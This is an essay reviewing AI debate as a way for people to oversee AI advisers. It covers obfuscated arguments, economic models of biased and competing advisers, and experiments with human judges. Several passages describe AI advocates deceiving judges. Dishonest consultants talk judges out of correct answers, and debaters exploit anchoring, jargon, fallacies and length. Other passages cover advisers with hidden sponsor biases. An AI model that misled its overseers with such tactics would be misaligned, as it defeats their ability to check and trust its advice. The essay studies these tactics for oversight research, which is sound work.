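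An advocate would be wrong to say that the failure of this argument shows the barrier is a bad investment. If the committee treats an unproven case as a reason not to build, the town will go without some barriers worth their cost. Brown-Cohen and colleagues can call this outcome safe because they are thinking of AI systems that shouldn't profit from lying. But a committee can do as much harm by wrongly refusing a barrier as by wrongly building one.

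The rule seems more reasonable for small margins than for long chains. If the benefits are 105 and the costs are 100, the members probably should hear that the analysis can't settle the matter. If the barrier prevented 300 million of damage, the analysis could overstate a figure by half and the barrier would still be worth its cost. An honest prover could then argue for a looser claim, such as "at least 150 million", which would still hold despite many small errors. Li and colleagues defend their own restriction similarly, saying that people should be very suspicious of any argument that relies on imprecise human judgments and could fail if any one of them is wrong.

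### How common the problem is in practice

In the comments under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Beth Barnes praised the mathematics of the new protocol but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Her main objection was that the protocol rules out any argument in which errors can build up, such as a proof that needs every step, and so doesn't solve the examples from 2020. She also called the paper's title, "Avoiding Obfuscation", a bit misleading. The July 2026 version keeps the title, though its abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem of obfuscated arguments.

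Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving, asked why this shouldn't count as substantial progress. He suggested that most people who knew about the problem hadn't realised that the protocol could still defeat liars, and that only honest advocates with unstable arguments would suffer. Barnes replied that she had always seen it as a problem for honest advocates, since a judge could ignore every argument that might be obfuscated. They seem to agree about what the theorem proves, but they differ on how much it matters, which depends on how often an honest advocate can find a stable argument.

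Barnes also gave reasons for hope. Her recipe might not work for every false claim, and honest debaters may usually have a short, sturdy argument. The debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She thought exceptions were easy to find but might be rare. She also hoped for a protocol that could recognise when debaters would be able to find any fault that existed, as mathematicians often can with a proposed lemma.

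Irving agreed with her assessment and added that experiments since 2020 had been too small in various ways to detect the problem. Brown-Cohen and Irving say their paper doesn't resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Barnes wants future experiments to use well-informed, well-trained judges and to test whether they reach the right answer very reliably, because debate can beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin and still give wrong answers too often to be trusted.

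Another commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the fault is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two similar systems, and that the protection fails if the prover is a much stronger or very different model. This is a problem for a committee that hires its advocates from rival vendors, because their models may not be similar enough.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the only trial so far in which models were trained on the protocol. Guan and Hou trained two copies of a language model with about a billion parameters, one as prover and the other as estimator, on multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Stronger models stood in for the human judge. The debates consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning, because the models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that revealed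 nothing. Guan and Hou argue that model size isn't the only cause, since ordinary training may not find the honest strategies that the theory recommends.

That worry is reasonable because the proof doesn't provide a practical way to find the estimator's probabilities. But the models in the trial were so weak that, before training, the estimator sometimes failed to output a valid probability. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what current advocates could do with a 60-step analysis, and nobody has yet measured how often such analyses contain faults that a capable opponent can't find.

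## Economic models of rival advisers with interests of their own

The proofs about debate assume that each advocate cares only about winning. Economists usually assume instead that advisers care about what the decision-maker does. A port company advising on the flood barrier wants a wide gap for its ships, and it would accept losing every argument if the committee still built the gap. AI advisers can get similar leanings from the vendor that trains them or the sponsor that pays for them.

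In these models, the advisers know something the decision-maker doesn't, and the decision-maker usually knows each adviser's bias. How much the decision-maker learns depends mainly on whether anyone can check the advisers' claims and whether the advisers' interests conflict.

### Evidence that a committee can check

Suppose a laboratory has tested the barrier's gates and graded them from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with each grade equally likely beforehand. The company that makes the gates has the report. It can show it to the committee or withhold it, but can't forge one, and it wants the committee to think as highly of the gates as possible.

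If the committee draws no conclusion from a company's silence, it will assume the average grade, 3. A company with a 4 or a 5 will therefore show its report. Only companies with a 1, 2 or 3 then stay silent, so the committee should take silence to mean about 2. That gives a company with a 3 a reason to show its report too. The remaining silent companies have an average of 1.5, so a company with a 2 also shows its report. Only a company with a 1 has no reason to show its report, and the committee can take silence to mean a 1. The committee therefore learns every grade, even though the company has no wish to be candid. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gave an early model of this kind.

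The reasoning requires the committee to know that the company has a report. Suppose there is an even chance that the laboratory never finished the test. In 100 such cases, the company has no report in 50 and a report with a grade of 1 or 2 in 20. If it stays silent in all 70, the average true grade across those cases is about 2.6. That is higher than either grade it is hiding, so it can safely withhold both.

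Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) how a rival adviser can help the committee. If an opponent of the barrier has the same report as the company, the opponent gains by showing it when the committee's guess is above the true grade, and the company gains by showing it when the guess is below. The committee no longer has to interpret silence, and it can even be naive about the advisers' motives. This works if, for every mistaken decision, at least one adviser prefers the correct decision and has the evidence to bring it about. If both advisers sell gates, a naive committee will never see a grade of 1. If the opponent has only an even chance of holding the report, a grade of 1 will come out only half the time.

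A committee that consults two AI advisers should care whether they have seen different records, which depends partly on how similar the vendors' models are. It also needs the evidence itself, because an AI system can cite a test report that doesn't exist. A citation counts as checkable only once the staff have found and read the report.

### Advice that nobody can check

Forecasts and professional judgments are harder to deal with. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for claims that a speaker can make without penalty and the listener can't verify. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that one biased expert can't convey everything he knows through cheap talk. Suppose an engineer always wants a wall a metre higher than the committee would. If the committee builds whatever height he recommends, he will add a metre. If it subtracts a metre to correct for this, he will add two. The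 committee can still believe a vague statement, such as "closer to eight metres than to four", but it can't rely on his exact figure.

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, added a second expert, who speaks after the first. If both experts are biased in the same direction, the decision-maker never gains by consulting both. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps. A single round doesn't reveal the whole truth, but letting the experts rebut each other can.

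A committee can get the truth from two experts who both want the wall too high by asking them separately and building the lower of the two heights they recommend. If one expert is truthful, the other gains nothing by exaggerating, because the committee ignores the higher figure. But Battaglini (1999), in a draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, points out that the experts could meet beforehand and agree to exaggerate together, and that the method also fails if there is even a tiny chance that an expert is honestly mistaken. AI advisers that had learned the same habit of exaggeration could both recommend too high a wall without meeting first.

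Battaglini's published version (2002) shows that the prospects for honest advice improve greatly when a decision involves more than one issue. Suppose the committee must choose the height of the wall and the width of the shipping gap. The port company wants a wider gap than the committee does but agrees about the height, while an insurer wants a higher wall but agrees about the gap. The committee can then ask the port company about the height and the insurer about the gap. Neither can influence the issue on which it is biased, so neither has a reason to lie, however strong its bias.

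This works even if both advisers are biased on both issues. Suppose one adviser wants the wall two metres higher and the gap one metre wider than is best for the committee. Battaglini assumes that an adviser's loss grows with the square of the distance from its favourite plan, so the committee's best plan gives this adviser a loss of 2² + 1² = 5. Raising the wall by one metre and narrowing the gap by two would increase the loss to 1² + 3² = 10, and the opposite change would increase it to 3² + 1² = 10. The adviser will therefore be truthful about any question that trades one metre of height against two of width, and the committee can rely on the other adviser for the rest.

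The method fails if the advisers' biases lie along the same line, so that one wants a higher wall and a wider gap and the other wants a lower wall and a narrower gap. A yes-or-no debate has much the same structure. A committee may therefore learn more from advisers who disagree with it about different things than from two who want opposite outcomes.

Battaglini's main example is the 1977 debate over the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives, in which the car industry talked almost entirely about jobs and environmentalists about health. Legislators learned a good deal from the two lobbies, but each lobby talked about the issue it cared about most. In the model, the committee instead trusts an adviser on the issue where the adviser and the committee agree, which, taken literally, means the House should have asked the carmakers about health.

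The committee also has to know how each adviser is biased. That may be difficult with AI systems, since AlgorithmWatch found a case in which changing the named politician's party reversed a model's answer. The advisers must be well informed too. Glynia (2022) finds that when two imperfectly informed experts speak in turn, they can't reveal the whole truth. They can still reveal some of it, provided that everyone knows how reliable their information is and that the experts lean in opposite directions.

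Much policy advice falls between evidence that can't be falsified and cheap talk, where lying costs nothing. Vaccari (2023) notes that people can often misreport information at a reasonable cost, for example by commissioning a slanted study. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) considers managers who can spend an organisation's resources on fabricating data. It finds that the only arrangement that is efficient, resistant to collusion and as small as possible is to consult agents with opposed interests in public, one after the other.

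Officials can make a claim easier to check by asking for the storm records behind it, and they can find advocates with opposed interests by looking at who gains from each recommendation. Advisers from different vendors may still have the same interests. If they do, and officials can't check their claims, a second adviser makes officials more confident but gives them little new information.

### Why advocates may search harder than a neutral investigator

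The models so far assume that advisers have their information from the start. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask who will make the effort to find it. Suppose there may be evidence both for and against the barrier, and both kinds take work to uncover. The committee can't see how hard anyone looked, so it can reward people only according to its final decision.

If a neutral investigator finds strong evidence on both sides, the committee keeps the existing defences, just as it would if he had found nothing. A reward based on the decision therefore cannot encourage him to look for evidence on both sides, and if he earns more when the committee acts, he has a reason to hide the evidence for one side. Two advocates avoid this problem because each is rewarded when its own side prevails, and so has a reason to search.

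This makes the advocates diligent, but each will still hide evidence that hurts its case, and the committee relies on the other to find it. The advantage also disappears if the committee can pay directly for a thorough search. It could measure an AI system's computing time, but the system can spend hours looking in the wrong place. A general-purpose model that a moderator tells to argue "no" earns no fee, so the theory applies to it only if its vendor trained it to search hard for whichever side it is assigned.

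Advisers can also choose which studies to carry out. Suppose members think there is a 30% chance that the barrier will pay for itself, and will vote for it if that rises to 50%. A supporter designs a study that always gives a favourable result if the barrier will pay for itself, and does so three times in seven if it won't. The result is then favourable 60% of the time, and half of those favourable results are wrong, so a favourable result raises the members' estimate to exactly 50%. They vote for the barrier twice as often as it would pay for itself, even though the supporter publishes every result and the members interpret it correctly. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow used the same figures in 2011 for a prosecutor persuading a judge.

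An opponent could commission another study to expose the false alarms. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, show that such competition tends to bring out more information if each adviser can choose any study, including one that builds on a rival's. Their *Competition in Persuasion* (2017) finds that the effect is otherwise ambiguous. The result depends on whether each adviser, acting alone, could bring out any further information, whatever the others have done. An opponent without access to the storm model could not do this, and adding advisers in that situation can leave the committee knowing less.

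Full disclosure may also require more rivals than a hearing could hold. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, Au and Kawai (2020) model advisers who each promote their own proposal to the same client. The advisers disclose more as their number grows, but disclose everything only in the limit as that number approaches infinity. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), two advisers revealed more than one did, and the people they advised earned more, but some information stayed hidden.

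### Rules for a very short debate

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) ask how a listener with little time should run a debate. In their model, five equally important pieces of evidence each favour one side or the other, and the correct decision is the one that most of them favour. Both debaters know all five pieces, but the listener knows none and has time to hear only two. A debater can present only evidence that really favours its side, so nobody can lie.

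Suppose the evidence consists of five studies of the barrier, numbered 1 to 5. Each is either favourable or unfavourable to an advocate's case, so there are 32 possible combinations. If the committee lets one advocate speak and accepts any two favourable studies, it will be wrong in ten of the 32 cases, because an advocate with exactly two will always win even though the other three are unfavourable. It can do better by requiring that the two favourable studies either both come from studies 1 to 3 or be studies 4 and 5. An advocate with three favourable studies can always meet this requirement, and one with exactly two usually can't.

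Two speakers do slightly better still if they speak in turn and the committee follows the right rule. Under this rule, the second advocate wins only by answering study 1 with study 2, study 2 with study 3 or 5, study 3 with study 4, study 4 with study 2 or 5, and study 5 with study 1 or 4. If the second advocate answers study 1 with study 4, the committee can take this as an admission that study 2 favours the first advocate.

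| How the committee decides | Wrong decisions in 32 cases |
|---|---|
| It always picks the same answer and hears nobody | 16 |
| One advocate wins with any two studies | 10 |
| The second advocate must answer from the same simple group of studies | 7 |
| Both advocates speak at once, under the best rule | 5 |
| One advocate speaks, under the best rule | 4 |
| The advocates speak in turn, under the best rule | 3 |

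People seem to reason a little like this already. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students to counter the example of Bangkok, where education had declined, by citing one city where it had improved. Half of the 38 students chose Manila over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels, although all four were equally good evidence. But the advantage of a second speaker depends on a rule that a legislature is unlikely to think of. With a rule simple enough to state in ordinary words, such as answering one Asian city with another, the two-speaker debate leads to seven mistakes, more than the best rule for one speaker.

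Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a procedure that makes no mistakes, provided the advocates are allowed to make false claims. The first advocate names three studies that it says support it, and the second wins only by showing that one of them doesn't. If most of the studies support the first advocate, it can name three that do. Otherwise, at least one of its claims must be false. But as in an AI debate, the opponent has to know which claim is false.

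### Several misaligned AI providers

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of economics to AI in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They ask when a user who consults several AI providers, none of which shares her goals, does as well as she would with a single provider that did. Each provider fixes in advance how its model will respond. The user then talks to each model privately, with no debate between the providers, and decides what to do.

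They require some weighted average of the providers' interests to come close to the user's own. Let *u* be how much the user values an action in a given situation, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *U*₁ to *U*ₖ be how much each of the *k* providers values it. There must be non-negative weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ and a constant *c* such that *w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c* is within ε of *u* for every action and situation. The user doesn't need to know the weights.

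In the example Collina and colleagues give, a doctor consults models that each favour a different company's drugs, and the biases cancel out. The biases of the committee's advisers might not cancel. Suppose the committee values a concrete barrier at 4 points, a steel one at 5, and no barrier at 6. One vendor's sponsor makes concrete, so that vendor values the concrete barrier 4 points more than the committee does, and another vendor does the same for steel. Their average values are 6, 7 and 6, which puts steel first. No weighting of the two vendors can remove the tilt towards building. If a third vendor values having no barrier 4 points more than the committee does, the average of all three equals the committee's own values plus a constant, so having no barrier correctly comes first.

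Collina and colleagues prove that when the condition holds, and one fully aligned provider could have shown the user her best action, she loses at most 2ε compared with having that provider. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no provider would gain by changing its model alone. To prove it, they suppose that one provider switches to the advice an aligned provider would give. The user would then act on that advice, whichever provider gave it. In equilibrium no provider gains from this switch, so the weighted average of their interests can't rise. That average is nearly the same as the user's own interest, so she can't gain much from the switch either.

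In a version that needs fewer assumptions, the user tests all the providers and then consults only the one that serves her best. A ministry could do this for tax forecasts, because it learns every year how accurate they were, but it could hardly do so for advice on flood barriers.

Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition could also arise by accident, if every vendor aims at the user's interests and errs in its own random direction. By their formula, 320 vendors would be enough for a choice among three options in five possible situations, with ε at 0.1 and 95% confidence. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the formula allows for the worst case, but it also assumes that the vendors' errors are independent.

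They tested the condition by having language models rate 1,000 ethical scenarios and a set of films, using 100 variations of a prompt to stand in for 100 providers. The best weighted mix had about 52% less squared error than the best single provider on the ethical scenarios and about 75% less on the films. For the ethical scenarios, though, the user was also a language model, and the first set of providers were rewordings of its own prompt, so their errors were likely to cancel. Six characters that differed more from one another, including a utilitarian and a legal analyst, gave similar results. When nine language models were compared with real people's answers to opinion surveys, the best mix also consistently matched a person better than any single model did.

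These tests show only that a good mix can exist. To examine whether competition leads users to good decisions, Collina and colleagues computed equilibria in small artificial games with up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicted, and in most cases she gained significantly when a second provider joined the first. But the simulated user drew the right conclusion from everything she learned, and Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their theory also assumes this. A committee that can't follow a 60-step analysis may not be able to do the same. Collina and colleagues also model a single user with one set of goals, whereas members of a legislature want different things, so a mix of providers that balances out for one party may be tilted against another.

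## Experiments in which people judged AI debates

In most of the economic models, the decision-maker draws the right conclusion from whatever the advisers reveal. Since 2022, several teams have tested how well real people judge when two advocates argue for different answers. Every question had a known answer, so the researchers could count how often the judges were right.

### Debates about short stories

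The early studies used a collection of hard reading questions called QuALITY, most of them about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked 194 online workers to choose between two answers in 90 seconds. The workers could open the story but didn't have time to read it. In some rounds they also saw short quotations chosen by writers who knew the story, and in others they saw the quotations and a paragraph arguing for each answer. They did best with the quotations alone, and a quarter of those who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

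Each writer had argued for one answer without replying to the case for the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added rebuttals. Its 16 judges, the better half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes for each judgment. With the arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, and otherwise abstained. With only the story and the quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. They did slightly worse with the debate, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

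In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), judges could not read the story itself. They saw only what the debaters wrote and the short passages the debaters quoted, which the software marked as genuine. Nineteen people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judge could question the debaters and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4 for consultancies.

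Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, and in about half of all mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key passage out of a dishonest consultant. Debate may have helped because an opponent could quote that passage. When judges of debates decided wrongly, the honest debater had often overlooked good evidence, and in a quarter of cases the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could rebut the other. A moderator could prevent such early stops by requiring at least two rounds.

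Debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy is barely statistically significant, and the team added consultancy several months into the study, so the two groups of sessions weren't perfectly matched. The advantage also disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters: judges were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy. GPT-4 kept repeating the same quotations, and it argued so unconvincingly for wrong answers that judges were more accurate when it had to defend one.

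In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from AI debaters. They had GPT-4-Turbo draft each argument 16 times and used a model to pick the most persuasive draft. Their 21 judges, whom they had trained and selected from 30, read three rounds totalling at most 900 words and never saw the story. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no adviser. Their accuracy was the same whether or not they could question the debaters. This is surprising, since judges who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever they doubt. It suggests that a committee's questions may add less than its members expect.

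Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advisers were, using AI models as judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This is good evidence for the premise that lies are harder to defend than to refute, at least for questions about a text that both sides can quote. The researchers stress that their results depend on the verified quotations. Without them, a debater could invent a different story and the judge could not detect it.

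### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges of the short stories had no opinion about the answer beforehand, but legislators often do. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the United States for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. All of them judged whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They answered once on their own and again after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. The AI systems could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, and the judges couldn't consult the sources themselves.

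Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with a gain of about seven points in each belief group. After consultancy, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Mainstream judges did 15 points better with debate than with consultancy, but about half of that gap arose because consultancy lowered their accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. Sceptical judges improved under both procedures. They did about five points better with debate, but that difference could be due to chance.

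Debate also improved the match between judges' confidence and their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. A judge who always answered 50% would score 0.25, so the judges did slightly better than that after a debate and worse after a consultancy.

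The experiment's design probably made debate look more effective than it was. All 68 people did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised, and they may also have been more careful and better at weighing arguments. They didn't know much more about COVID-19, since their initial answers were only about two points more accurate.

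Rahman and colleagues also built simulated judges by giving GPT-4o the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of real participants. After debates, these judges were right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew the judge's profile and 77.3% if they didn't. GPT-4o without a profile was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as the human judges. The simulated judges were more accurate than the people they imitated but gave the same verdict as those people only about two thirds of the time. When the team tested climate claims, using only AI judges, a consultant arguing for a falsehood again lowered accuracy sharply, while accuracy after debates was more stable.

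### Judges who know little about the subject

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, with 507 people across five experiments. The experiments covered ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know only vaguely, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. In one question, people chose between a true statement, that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and a false one, that it funded research and then gave up the idea as unviable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued the question in three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. The researchers told the judges not to look anything up, and each judged only one session.

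Among the 92 people in the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who heard a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Similar shares of the two groups switched from a wrong answer to the right one (19 of 92 after a debate and 16 of 80 after a consultancy). But only 4 of the 38 people who started with the right answer abandoned it after a debate, compared with 18 of 41 after a consultancy. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern among their mainstream judges, who abandoned a correct answer in 9% of debates and 23% of consultancies. In both studies, the second adviser helped mainly by stopping the first from talking people out of correct answers.

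Only 53 of the 92 people (57.6%) were right at the end, and coin tosses would do at least as well about 9% of the time. The group's accuracy also started unusually low, which left more room to improve. Two other groups in the study read debates in the same way before a discussion. Across all three groups, accuracy among 324 people rose from 48% to 59%. This combined result is probably the better estimate, and 59% is clearly above chance.

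Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. It raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while debate raised it from 58 to 68. Confidence after a debate gave some indication of accuracy. In a pooled sample of people who had read debates, those whose confidence was 85 or higher were right 75% of the time, but only 28% were that confident. People who had been less sure beforehand seemed to gain more from the debate, but the difference was about four points and could be due to chance.

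Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they had learned to a related question. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question it hadn't addressed directly. For example, after reading the debate about the 1970s ban, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as people who answered the question that was debated. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. It may, but the plausible difference between the two groups ranges from about 13 points worse to 15 points better, and 58.4% isn't significantly above chance in a group this size.

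### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues tried two ways of combining the judgments of several people, as a committee does. For voting, they sorted 216 people who had already read debates into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted each group's majority answer. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When more confident people's votes got more weight, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These were the largest gains among the ways of combining judges, though after the debate only two more of the 72 groups were correct with weighting than without it.

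Most of the benefit of voting comes from simple arithmetic. If three people are each right 59% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 63% of the time. With fifteen such people, the majority is right about 75% of the time. A real committee would probably gain less, because members who hear the same weak argument from the honest side will tend to make the same mistake.

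Groups of two to four people read a debate, then discussed it for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another version, one person discussed the question with two AI models. Confidence rose again, and accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance. If committees behave the same way, members should record their votes before discussion, because it may make them more confident without making them more accurate.

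### AI models as judges of the same debates

When Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI models as judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which might be chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks, and the larger models could probably already answer most of the questions.

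To imitate mistaken people, the team instructed some models to hold a false belief about the general subject. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the right answer 13% of the time before a debate and 8% after it, while people who really held such a belief went from 20% to 44%. The model may just have been following its instructions. Simulated judges did better than people in one study and much worse in the other, so a ministry couldn't learn how legislators would respond to a debate by rehearsing it before simulated legislators.

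Adding more AI judges didn't reliably help either. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. When panels of copies didn't need a consensus, a judge who alone had the right answer gave in to the other two more often than one who alone had the wrong answer. Discussion did help panels of seven that mixed different models, raising accuracy from 58% to 64%. But the judges on those panels also had different invented backgrounds, so the mix of models may not be the reason.

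### The choice of baseline

| Study | Judges | What the judges couldn't see | Right after debate | Right in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 194 online workers | Most of the story, for lack of time | No gain | Highest with story and quotations only |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | 16 selected freelancers | Much of the story, for lack of time | 72% | 75% with story and quotations only |
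| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 19 people, mostly student debaters | The story | 84% | 74% consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 trained judges | The story | 88% | 78% consultancy, 60% unaided |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people with known views | The sources cited | 70% | 60% consultancy, 63% unaided |
| Carro and colleagues, main debate group | 92 online participants | Any outside source | 58% | 49% consultancy, 41% unaided |

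In each of the last four rows, debate beats consultancy by nine or ten points. But consultancy is a weak baseline here, because the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Khan and colleagues found judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which lowered the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues chose this baseline to represent a worst case, in which an AI system has learned to sound right.

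An official using a chatbot is usually in a different position from the judges in these experiments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people using AI often must decide whether to accept a single model's answer. Nobody has told that model to argue for a wrong answer half the time, and it is presumably right more than half the time.

The COVID-19 results give a rough idea of how much this matters. Judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. If they had reacted the same way to a consultant that was right 70% of the time, they would have been right about 70% of the time, the same as after a debate. With a consultant that was right 90% of the time, they would have been right 79% of the time, compared with 90% if they had believed everything it told them.

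The ten-point advantage therefore can't be carried over to an adviser that is usually right. Officials still shouldn't trust a good adviser blindly, because they rarely know how often it is right on questions like theirs, and an adviser with a hidden bias could be accurate on everything except the decisions its sponsor cares about. A fairer comparison for debate would be "open consultancy", in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. *Open consultancy* argues that this can work even with an untrustworthy AI system, provided its training makes its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) included open consultancy in experiments with AI judges, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also used a consultant that didn't have to argue for a falsehood. None of the human studies in the table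 used such a consultant.

Improving on a judge's unaided accuracy is harder when the judge already knows something about the subject. In both the COVID-19 study and the science study, people were slightly less accurate after hearing a consultant than before. Debate made them more accurate in both studies, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The unaided answer was a first impression, while sessions in the COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes. A committee member could use those 11 minutes to read the storm records or ask staff about them.

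The two studies by Parrish and colleagues come closest to testing whether the arguments themselves help, since they gave everyone the same time limit and access to the source. They found no benefit from the arguments. However, the debates were very short and written by people, so AI advocates might do better. A trial for a legislature would need a comparison group that spends the same amount of time with the documents and an ordinary AI adviser.

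### How accurate a verdict a government would need

A committee would get 12 out of 100 questions wrong at the accuracy Khan and colleagues found, 30 wrong at the accuracy in the COVID-19 study, and about 41 wrong at the pooled accuracy in the science study. Whether that is good enough depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. Suppose a flood barrier costs 100 million and would prevent 300 million in damage if it works, but none if it doesn't. Building it either gains 200 million or loses 100 million, so it is worth building if its chance of working is above one in three. If the members start out undecided, a "yes" verdict from a procedure that is right 70% of the time is enough.

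Suppose a committee must decide whether an old dam is safe, and wrongly calling it safe would do fifty times as much harm as wrongly calling it unsafe. The members should then call it safe only if they are more than 98% sure. Judges in these studies were not right that often, even when they were most confident. Khan and colleagues got 94% accuracy by counting only judgments made with at least 75% confidence, which covered about two thirds of the questions. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time. The chance of an error also grows when a decision depends on several disputed facts. If a committee has an 88% chance of being right on each of three independent questions, it gets all three right only 68% of the time.

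The highest accuracies come from the studies in which software verified every quotation, so they may be a reasonable guide to disputes about what a document says but a poor guide to disputes about forecasts. The documents were also short, and the judges read about 1,000 words or less of debate about a story or a single claim, whereas the flood analysis has 200 pages and 60 linked steps. This left little room for an obfuscated argument, and the researchers hadn't trained the debaters specifically to mislead the judge, as researchers in other experiments have. In the studies with AI debaters, people judged debates between copies of the same model, not between systems from rival vendors.

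The judges in these experiments were students, freelancers and online workers, not legislators or officials. If they answered wrongly, they lost a small bonus or dropped on a leaderboard. An official may have a party line to follow or a past decision to defend, which could make her harder to correct than someone with a vague, mistaken idea about supersonic aircraft. Higher stakes might also make her more careful, and these experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

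None of the studies asked people to judge a question about values. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a researcher from the team that ran the 2023 debates rejects the idea that a truthful AI system could just tell people the right thing to do, because people value different things and are often wrong about what they want. Debaters would need to know a judge's values to tell which arguments matter to her, and the members of a committee have different values.

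## Experiments on how debaters can mislead a judge

Most debaters in these experiments were told to win but were not told to exploit known weaknesses in human judgment. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one side does exploit them. They used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had most often blamed. Each of the 369 judges read one debate without seeing the story, and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

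### Four rhetorical devices

Each side gave an opening, an argument and a rebuttal. Liu and colleagues first generated a plain version of the debate, then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to use a single device. For anchoring, the side relied on information the judge had met early on. For fallacies, it used faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two explanations. For jargon, it used technical or legal language that added nothing. For length, it wrote more and was given one extra supporting reason, so the added text wasn't all padding. The honest side used the device in half of the rewritten debates and the dishonest side in the other half.

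The side that spoke first won 67% of the verdicts when it used a device and 50% when its opponent used one. Using a device gained a side about half of that gap, or 8.6 percentage points on average, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 14.2 points. Because honest and dishonest sides used the devices equally often, this figure measures how much the devices shifted verdicts towards the side using them, whichever answer it defended.

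The study can't show which device did the most harm. The estimates were 11.1 points for length, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies, but none was statistically significant on its own. Only about 80 people judged debates with each device, and the plausible range for length runs from −0.8 to 22.3 points.

Liu and colleagues also screened every rewritten debate with six AI models. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated it again. Ordinary jargon, without this screening, would probably have less effect. But a vendor that wanted to win a hearing could test its arguments on model judges in the same way, so the screened debates may fairly represent what a determined advocate would present.

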